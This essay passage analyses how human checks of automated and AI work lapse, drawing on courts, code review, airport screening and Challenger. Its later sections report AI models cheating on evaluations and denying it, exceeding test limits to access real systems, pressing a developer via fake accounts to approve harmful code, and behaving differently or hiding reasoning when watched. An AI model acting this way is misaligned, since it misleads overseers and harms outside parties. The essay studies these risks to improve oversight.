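Courts have punished invented citations for more than three years, and at least one has turned the general duty into an explicit rule. That is the longest record of the three, but new cases keep appearing steadily, so many filers still don't check. Amazon's reset had an end date from the start, and no published account establishes whether the two-review requirement lasted beyond its 90 days. In an October 2026 memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the company's engineering leaders told developers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. At curl, the ban on rewards has lasted ten months, but the October limits are only weeks old, and Stenberg warns that they may not be the last.

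Advice without enforcement has a poor record in aviation, where some airlines still discouraged hand flying years after the FAA had recommended it.

The courts' check also hasn't yet been tested under the conditions in which professions usually stop checking. Lawyers are now often reminded that AI invents cases. If better models make that rare, a lawyer may look up thousands of citations without finding a false one, and the same $200 check will become harder to justify to a client.

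## Signs that a check is about to lapse

If a law firm's lawyers were about to stop looking up citations, the firm would want to know before an invented case reached a judge. It could watch for people rejecting less work, spending less effort on each item, letting a queue build up or finding private ways around the check. Other possible signs are a rule change, less practice doing the work by hand, or a new argument that the check was never much good. A sign is a useful warning only if it appears before the lapse and seldom appears when nothing is wrong.

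### Comparing the signs with the cases

A growing review queue means that something has to change, but people don't always stop checking by hand. Meta's queue of unreviewed code was growing before it handed low-risk changes to an automatic reviewer. The queue at curl was growing too, but its maintainers limited submissions so that they could keep checking.

Private workarounds are a more specific sign. Many Claude Code users wrote rules to skip permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there had got used to handling minor faults without reporting or analysing them, until their practice no longer matched the written procedures. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings, and the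 reactor partly melted down. Anthropic could count its users' workarounds because its software recorded them, whereas investigators had to reconstruct those at Three Mile Island after the accident. Other plants may have had similar habits without having an accident.

A rule change is easy to date but often comes too late to be a useful sign. The repeal of section 69, for example, was itself the lapse. Before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the rules had let Boeing's own employees do much of the plane's safety analysis on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement was publicly known, but it followed decades of generally successful cooperation, so few people would have taken it as a warning.

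Simon Willison recorded his own change of practice as it happened. His rule had been not to add AI-written code to a project unless he could explain exactly what it did. In October 2025 he suspected that a key skill was sensing which code did not need close review, and said this felt "deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). By May he had stopped reviewing every line, even in software meant for real use, as he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026). (Vibe coding means letting an AI write code without reading it.) The blog post *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* places his old rule about a year before this admission. Willison has since argued that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

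Willison may be right, even though he made the argument after his practice had changed. The Law Commission, by contrast, criticised section 69 two years before Parliament repealed it. A better test of such an argument than its timing is whether it comes with a replacement for the check. Parliament did not replace section 69. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wants a higher standard for Claude's production code than for human code, and Willison quotes his list of the automated tests and reviews Anthropic uses to enforce it. But the list doesn't show what share of errors those checks catch.

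| Sign | Case | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rejections | Reviewers of agents' code on GitHub | Unclear, since checking may not have got worse | Good counts, ambiguous meaning |
| Less effort per item | The same reviewers, who wrote 28% fewer words per review | Unclear for the same reason | Good counts, ambiguous meaning |
| Growing queue | Code changes at Meta | Before the company automated some reviews | Company records, used to justify its tool |
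| Growing queue | Reports to curl | No lapse followed | The lead developer's account |
| Private workarounds | Rules to skip Claude Code's prompts | Before the default changed, but probably after many users had stopped reading | Usage counts from the vendor |
| Private workarounds | Three Mile Island | Before the accident | Reconstructed afterwards |
| Change of rule | Repeal of section 69 | The lapse itself | Public and dated |
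| Less practice by hand | Airline pilots | Before some failed takeovers, though the duty to monitor never lapsed | Small experiments, mostly without an earlier baseline |
| New argument against the check | Section 69 | Two years before the repeal | Public and dated |
| New argument against the check | Willison's code reading | After he stopped reading every line | Dated, but only one person |

### What a falling rejection rate can mean

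Teams can most easily measure how often reviewers reject work, because review software usually records it. If f is the share of good work that reviewers wrongly reject, the rejection rate r is

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

The outputs that reviewers reject include wrong work that they catch and good work that they turn down. Suppose they never reject good work. If 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they reject 14% of all outputs. That rate would halve to 7% if only 10% of outputs were wrong, but also if reviewers caught only 35% of the wrong ones.

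| | Before | Better work | Worse checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate (d) | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Rejection rate (r) | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Share of all outputs that are wrong and escape | 6% | 3% | 13% |

A falling rejection rate can mean that the output has improved or that the checking has got worse. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, so they reject 14% of all outputs. If either the error rate or the detection rate halves, the rejection rate falls to 7%. But reviewers miss errors in 3% of outputs if the error rate halved, and in 13% if the detection rate did. A steady rejection rate can be just as misleading. If the error rate doubles to 40% while the detection rate halves to 35%, reviewers still reject 14% of outputs, but they now miss errors in 26%. The rejection rate can also fall because reviewers stop turning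 down good work. If they used to reject 5% of correct outputs as well, the rejection rate would start at 18% and drop to 14% when they stopped, with no change in the error rate or the detection rate.

Requests for changes halved among the GitHub reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed, but the formula can't distinguish weaker inspection from better code. The effort put into each review, measured by comments, doesn't settle it either. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose approval rate stayed level commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker inspection, but better code could also have reduced the number of comments.

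If a team could count every error that escaped, it could calculate both the error rate, p, and the detection rate. For example, if reviewers rejected 7% of the output, all of it wrong, and another 13% was wrong but escaped, the error rate would be 20% and the detection rate 35%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs back to the merged pull requests that introduced them. It compares agents' work with people's in each quarter of development, and found a statistically significant difference only in the fourth. Like a count of reverts, this method misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet. If only half the escaped errors in the example had been noticed, the team would calculate a detection rate of 52% instead of 35%.

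### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures the detection rate directly. The team slips known errors into the work under review and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 70 of 100, a 7% rejection rate on the ordinary work means that about 10% of it is wrong (0.07 ÷ 0.7). If they catch 35, about 20% is wrong. When reviewers also reject good work, the team has to include some items it knows are sound, to measure f, and then

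p = (r − f) ÷ (d − f).

With 100 seeds, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 35%. With 20 seeds, the margin is about 20 points, and the ranges for 70% and 35% overlap. Smaller declines take far more seeds to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, a team would need about 350 seeds before the fall and another 350 after it.

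Airports run the best-documented tests of this kind. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system shows her at once whether the threat was planted. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of the planted images must take more training. The images also give screeners practice with threats they would otherwise hardly ever see. Planting test targets is an older idea than baggage screening, and Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion of it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

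Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. About 2.9% of bags had one. The researchers calculated how many images each screener had to see before scores could reliably separate good screeners from weaker ones. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people rather than chance. By the last half-year, it took 189. Buser and colleagues recommend that this share be at least 80% if a score can send someone back to training. Reaching 80% took 324 images in the last half-year, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

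The test had become less informative because most screeners were now scoring close to the maximum. They may have got better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognize the planted images. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures, showing some 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. An average screener saw 345 planted images every six months. The study couldn't separate the two explanations, so a rising score on old planted images is as ambiguous as a falling rejection rate.

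Planted threats can also be easier to find than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images of planted threats. They judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of planted threats. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the rest.

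Airports also run a harder, covert test, in which people go through security with real prohibited items in their luggage. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests, so the images are useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They may also create a risk, because a screener used to seeing only planted threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted. The airport's data couldn't be used to measure false alarms either, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

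*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended pooling a lot of data and using a large library of representative threats. Testing code reviewers with planted bugs would require the same, and representative bugs are hard to choose. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs. Claude found all five bugs of a familiar kind in every run. For bugs that only someone who knew a particular business's conventions could recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one such case, all five reviews raised an unrelated worry and declared the faulty calculation correct. A company could therefore make the same reviewer look perfect or useless by choosing different bugs to plant.

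*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on real bugs from a project's history, which people had found and fixed either during review or after the code was merged. The AI reviewers missed more than 20% of them. Because people had found every bug in the collection, the test can't show whether AI catches bugs that people miss.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing AI reviewers by planting defects in realistic pull requests, because the number and speed of comments don't show whether a review improves the code. A team could test its human reviewers the same way, as Anthropic did when it showed each of its 1,053 testers a planted dangerous command. The team would have to make sure that a planted bug could never reach users, and the tests would add to the workload of reviewers who may already have too much to read.

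### How a shortcut becomes the standard

A check can also lapse in small steps that each seem justified. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board, because seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

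The shuttle's O-rings were not designed to erode. When engineers found erosion after a flight, they analysed it and tried a fix, such as the heat-resistant putty described in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The next shuttle came back safely, so they accepted that amount of damage. From then on they compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived rather than with the original design.

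In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why damage to the booster seals didn't stop the launches. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Worse damage sometimes appeared, but in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it again. Eventually erosion was so common that it looked normal. The formal review before each launch relied on the engineers' own analysis, so it confirmed their conclusions. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then, according to Barkett and colleagues, people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, whereas earlier NASA had to establish that it was safe.

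The space shuttle's 24 successful launches before the Challenger accident were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. NASA's managers put the risk of a crash at one in 100,000 launches, while the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, calculated about one in 100. Even at Feynman's figure, there was a 79% chance that 24 launches in a row would succeed, so the record was hardly evidence against his figure. Similarly, a reviewer who has skimmed two dozen code changes and heard of no trouble has learned little about whether skimming is safe.

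NASA introduced many reforms after the *Challenger* accident, but it undid some and never fully carried out others. In 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting damage from falling foam, much as it had accepted O-ring erosion before *Challenger*.

Vaughan disagreed with the official report and concluded that *Challenger* was lost through a mistake, not misconduct. Allinson (1998) replied in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Vaughan's own evidence pointed to deliberate choices. Senior officials had cut safety staff and testing, and ignored a 1984 warning from NASA's own advisory panel that the shuttle was not ready for routine operation. NASA had also picked the booster design that ranked last of four for engineering. Allinson also cites Feynman's comparison with a bridge: if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed,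 and the uncracked part is not a safety margin.

Both accounts could be partly right, since engineers may have sincerely accepted the erosion while the officials above them knowingly cut safety work. An observer could have found the budget cuts and ignored warnings in records made at the time, but people who sincerely believe a risk is acceptable won't report that their standards have slipped.

Several writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Johann Rehberger, in a December 2025 essay quoted by Willison, argues that companies let AI systems act on text from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions, and mistake the lack of a successful attack for security. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same pressures as NASA and Boeing. They concede that the evidence could also fit companies that are learning as they go. To tell the difference, they propose checking whether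 a company revises its safety policies in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosens them in response to competitors, which would suggest slipping standards. They have not yet run this test. They chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so their cases can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid disaster.

### What people could have known at the time

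NASA's safety cuts, the advisory panel's warning, Meta's queue and the Law Commission's proposal were all on record before anything went wrong or any check was dropped. The spread of rules for skipping Claude Code's prompts was also on record, although only Anthropic could see the totals. An observer could have taken these as signs of strain, but not as proof that more errors would follow.

The meaning of the O-ring erosion was much clearer in hindsight. Engineers documented it openly, but every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, and an engineer in 1984 had to decide which ones mattered. In ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), Vaughan describes her study as a retrospective analysis based on archives and interviews. A researcher working this way already knows which part failed and can trace it back through the records.

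Some warning signs reveal only a complete lapse. Yu and colleagues suggest having someone look again when a reviewer approves many changes in a row. A careful reviewer who rejects 7% of changes will approve 30 in a row about 11% of the time, while someone who approves everything will always do so. But a reviewer who catches half the share of errors she once did, when 20% of changes still contain errors, also rejects 7%, so she will approve 30 in a row as often as the careful reviewer.

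A team can make gradual decline easier to see by writing down a limit before it has any results to explain away. For example, it might decide to reduce reviewers' workloads whenever they catch fewer than half of a new set of planted errors. Managers could still relax the limit later, as NASA in effect did with O-ring erosion on the space shuttle, but they would have to change a written number and give a reason.

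## Forecasting human oversight of advanced AI

A team whose check still works can watch it for signs of strain. But a forecaster predicting whether people will still check the work of much more capable AI systems in a few years has to look at what happened in similar situations.

A family planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the builder's estimate for each stage, or by checking how long the last 50 similar kitchens took. Those similar past cases are called a reference class. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting from the reference class, because people who plan stage by stage tend to leave out delays they can't foresee. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case.

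Autopilots, spreadsheets, proof checkers and Horizon make a poor reference class because there are too few such cases. If people had given up routine hand checks in six of eight cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%, even if the eight were a random sample.

These cases are also not a random sample, because some are known mainly for ending in disaster. Suppose machines became reliable in 100 professions and only 30 of those stopped checking by hand. If half of those 30 became well known, but only one in 20 of the other 70, a researcher would find 15 professions that stopped checking and three or four that continued. She would conclude that about 80% of professions stop checking, when the true figure is 30%.

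The cases also differ in what replaced the check. Laboratories adopted tested rules and control samples, and mathematicians rely on proof checkers, while English courts presumed that computers worked correctly instead of requiring proof. A forecaster will be more optimistic about advanced AI if they group it with proof checkers than if they group it with Horizon. The cases are therefore a better guide to whether people will keep examining every result as output grows than to whether it will be safe to stop.

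### Five points of comparison

We can compare AI agents with earlier tools on the features that made it safer or more dangerous to drop a check, instead of choosing one class.

| | A favourable earlier case | An unfavourable earlier case | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable behaviour | A proof checker treats the same file the same way each time | Every spreadsheet was a new program | The same request can give different results, and companies often replace the model |
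| Visible errors | Customers noticed at once when Amazon's site failed | A wrong total looked like a right one | Some failures came to light only after a search |
| Independence of the checker | Different people wrote the checkers for Lean proofs | The Post Office investigated shortfalls that its own system reported | Models often check models from the same company |
| Ease of reversal | A doctor can repeat a blood test | Subpostmasters went to prison | Teams can undo a code change, but not every action on outside systems |
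| Retained human skill | Airlines must test pilots' flying | Pilots navigated badly without the computer | No general rule makes programmers practise without AI |

Agents' behaviour may change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If so, a good record with one model is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

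Errors can also be hard to see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed some records, and the company did not discover the fourth case, from January, until August.

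An AI model can fail at a task but appear to have completed it by exploiting a flaw in the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before and after release, reports cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models cheated in one set of security tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

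After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic could hardly have reviewed these by hand, since one person working full time would need about 80 years at a minute per record, but using Claude meant that Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, though it may have missed incidents that Claude can't recognise. The August risk report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

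Many mistakes by AI agents are easy to reverse, since a team can restore the old version of a program, but others affect people who never agreed to be involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off, so the share would probably be much lower in ordinary use. Unlike an autopilot, which can mislead the pilot who monitors it but can't pressure her, an AI agent can press people to approve its work. In one incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to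 approve harmful code.

AI agents pose a similar risk to human skill as autopilot does, but with fewer precautions. Regulators require airlines to test pilots in simulators, though the tests are imperfect, while a programmer can go for years without finding a fault unaided. Some of the skill needed for oversight may never have existed, because nobody has long experience of supervising agents that do a day's work in an hour.

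On these five points, advanced AI looks worse than compilers or laboratory analysers. It compares best on whether its actions can be reversed, at least while agents work on things their users can restore.

### When a model suspects a test

People who test a tool assume that it behaves the same when no one is testing it. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption by programming diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. None of the autopilots, compilers or accounting programs described earlier could recognize on its own that it was being tested, but an AI model sometimes can.

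AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of new models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports.

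If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, test results can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will see misconduct in only 0.08% of runs (4% of 2%). In 1,000 runs, they have a 45% chance of seeing none, in which case they would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, misconduct will occur in 1.8% of that work, more than 20 times the rate in the tests. Running more of these tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.08% rate.

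AISI's 96% does not show that this is happening, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and conclude that it isn't, or conclude that it is and behave no differently. All the runs were tests, so there is also no comparable figure for ordinary work. If the model considered the possibility just as often there, doing so would not make the test results misleading. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use separately from its ability to do so. For example, a model that always suspects a test has a strong tendency to make the distinction but no ability to make it correctly.

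After the Mythos 5 incident, newer models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The test results alone can't settle the question, since either would produce good behaviour in a test.

Random sampling is less vulnerable to this problem than staged tests are. If a company picks finished work from ordinary use, the model did that work before anyone knew which items people would examine. The model may behave differently because the company samples some of its work, but if the company always does so, the sample still shows how the model behaves under those conditions. Reviewers can still miss errors they don't recognise, however, and a fault that a model deliberately hides may be harder to spot than an accidental one.

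Seeded-error tests may overstate how often an AI reviewer detects bugs. A human reviewer usually can't tell a well-made planted bug from a natural one, but an AI reviewer might notice that a bug looks artificial and search the rest of the code more carefully than it normally would. Teams can reduce this risk by planting copies of bugs that occurred in real work and by comparing the reviewer's effort on seeded and ordinary changes. Staged opportunities for misconduct may understate how often a model misbehaves, since a model that recognises one may behave well just that once.

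Many AI models write out reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs that a model is treating a task as a possible test. That evidence may be getting weaker. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

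### What outsiders could judge in 2026

Anthropic argued in its August report that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or training.

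Jurkovic and colleagues also judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review's reassurance rests on the limits of what models could do in July 2026, and it will stop holding as they become more capable. The low risk at that time is therefore little evidence that the checks would work on a stronger model.

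METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and called the work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators more access.

More access did not make all the evidence public. In November, METR published a second study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on extensive private data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help competitors. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the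 July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders could therefore read an informed opinion about oversight at Anthropic, but could not check most of the evidence behind it. That is more than anyone outside the Post Office had when it was prosecuting people over Horizon. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and, in places, what kind of evidence it was.

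### Laws that require a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some police work. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

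These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as toys. The duties don't generally cover a company that uses a coding agent to write ordinary software.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. A policy can also lead people to accept a faulty system, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the system does harm, that official may be blamed for errors she had little chance of catching. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works,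 and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's claim about ability, though they don't show that overseers always fail. In 2023 Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepted that overseers are often unreliable and argued for institutions designed around that fact, with limited powers, collective decisions and outside scrutiny of overseers. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive, and suitable intentions. Both replies keep a role for individual overseers, provided somebody checks whether the conditions are met.

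European airport rules offer a practical answer to Green's criticism because they require human screeners and extra training for those who find too few planted threats. Article 14 contains no comparable test, but its word "effectively" would allow regulators to demand evidence of a detection rate. If they instead accept that someone has been assigned to oversee the system and can stop it, Green's criticism will apply in full.

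On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

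Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a committee transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham quotes AISI's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, which AISI calls highly uncertain. The guardrails do not require a person to approve each output. A country could meet the first with automated monitors and a few people able to shut a system down, so long as the monitors work. Byrne, a member of parliament, asked Burnham about the evidence Anthropic had redacted, an issue directly relevant to whether independent experts' checks can convince anyone else.

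### Less checking, required checking or better tools

Some people want human checking to shrink as fast as measured results allow. The Claude Code team works this way, and the evidence for this approach is strong where errors are easy to reverse and someone counts them. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, relying on people instead of the classifier would have let far more dangerous commands through. Answering the prompts also takes time that people could spend on Claude's plans, which they do read.

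But this position depends on how reliable the measurements are. A low measured error rate justifies less than it seems to if a model may behave better in tests than in use, or if errors take months to surface, especially when the rate comes from a company that sells the product.

A fixed rule requiring human review does not depend on anyone's estimate of the error rate, and a company can't drop it in a busy quarter. It also makes someone accountable. This matters most for decisions such as an arrest or the release of a dangerous model, where a mistake can't be undone and the person harmed has no say in how carefully anyone checks. But under such a rule, reviewers can keep signing off after they have stopped checking. This would be almost certain if the rule covered every output, because they would have thousands of harmless items to approve. If it covered only a few irreversible decisions,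 they would have time to think about each one.

Others would focus on better ways of checking. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to develop shared technical practices with companies, which could later become formal standards, but does not seek to make them compulsory. A better tool can raise the detection rate without requiring people to pay attention for longer, as Lean's checkers did for proofs. However, most work given to AI has no complete specification, so no tool can determine whether it is right.

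The tools also depend on how AI companies build their models. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. If developers train models whose reasoning nobody can read, better monitors will have less to examine. A voluntary standard may not prevent that if such models are cheaper or more capable, so people who favour better tools may also need a rule.

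These positions conflict most over irreversible decisions by systems that may recognise when they are being tested. A required human decision is worth keeping in those cases even when the measurements look good, because those measurements may be unreliable. The case for reducing routine checks is much stronger when the work is reversible and people review random samples of it.

### Four conditional forecasts

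The record is too thin for precise probabilities, but it does support some forecasts that later evidence could prove wrong.

By the end of 2028, most code changes at companies that rely heavily on agents will be merged without review by a second person, provided that the number of agent-written changes keeps growing much faster than the number of reviewers and visible failures do not rise sharply. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with no human review nearly tripled in little more than a year. The forecast would be refuted if records from several such companies showed that a second person still reviewed more than half of all changes. It could well be wrong, since review of agents' code in public projects became more common during 2025 and early 2026.

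If a law requires a person to review and approve each AI output but nobody tests the reviewers, they will probably catch fewer than half of the serious errors in their ordinary work. This forecast is based on the experiments with rare targets and wrong advice, and on Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. Once Article 14 applies, regulators could test it by planting realistic errors at a range of organisations without warning the reviewers. If reviewers who had never been tested this way caught most of the errors, the forecast would be wrong and Green's argument would be much weaker.

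If an AI agent causes a failure that outsiders can see and that costs its operator money or creates legal trouble, the operator will probably bring back human approval within six months, but only for the kind of action that failed. Amazon added human approval for access to live systems even after an incident it described as minor. Several costly public failures with no new human check would count against this forecast, as would a lasting return to human approval of every action. The forecast doesn't cover failures that mainly harm people with no power over the operator, as Horizon's did.

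Finally, if models continue to suspect they are being tested much more often in staged tests than in real work, staged tests will understate how often they misbehave on similar real tasks. This is the least certain of the four forecasts, because it assumes that suspicion changes behaviour, and researchers still disagree about how much of the recent improvement suspicion explains. To check it, evaluators would need to compare each model's conduct in staged tests with a random sample of its ordinary work, matched for difficulty and opportunity to do harm. If several models misbehaved equally often in both, despite suspecting a test far more often in the staged runs, that would refute the forecast and give companies better grounds for relying on such tests when they decide which human checks to drop.
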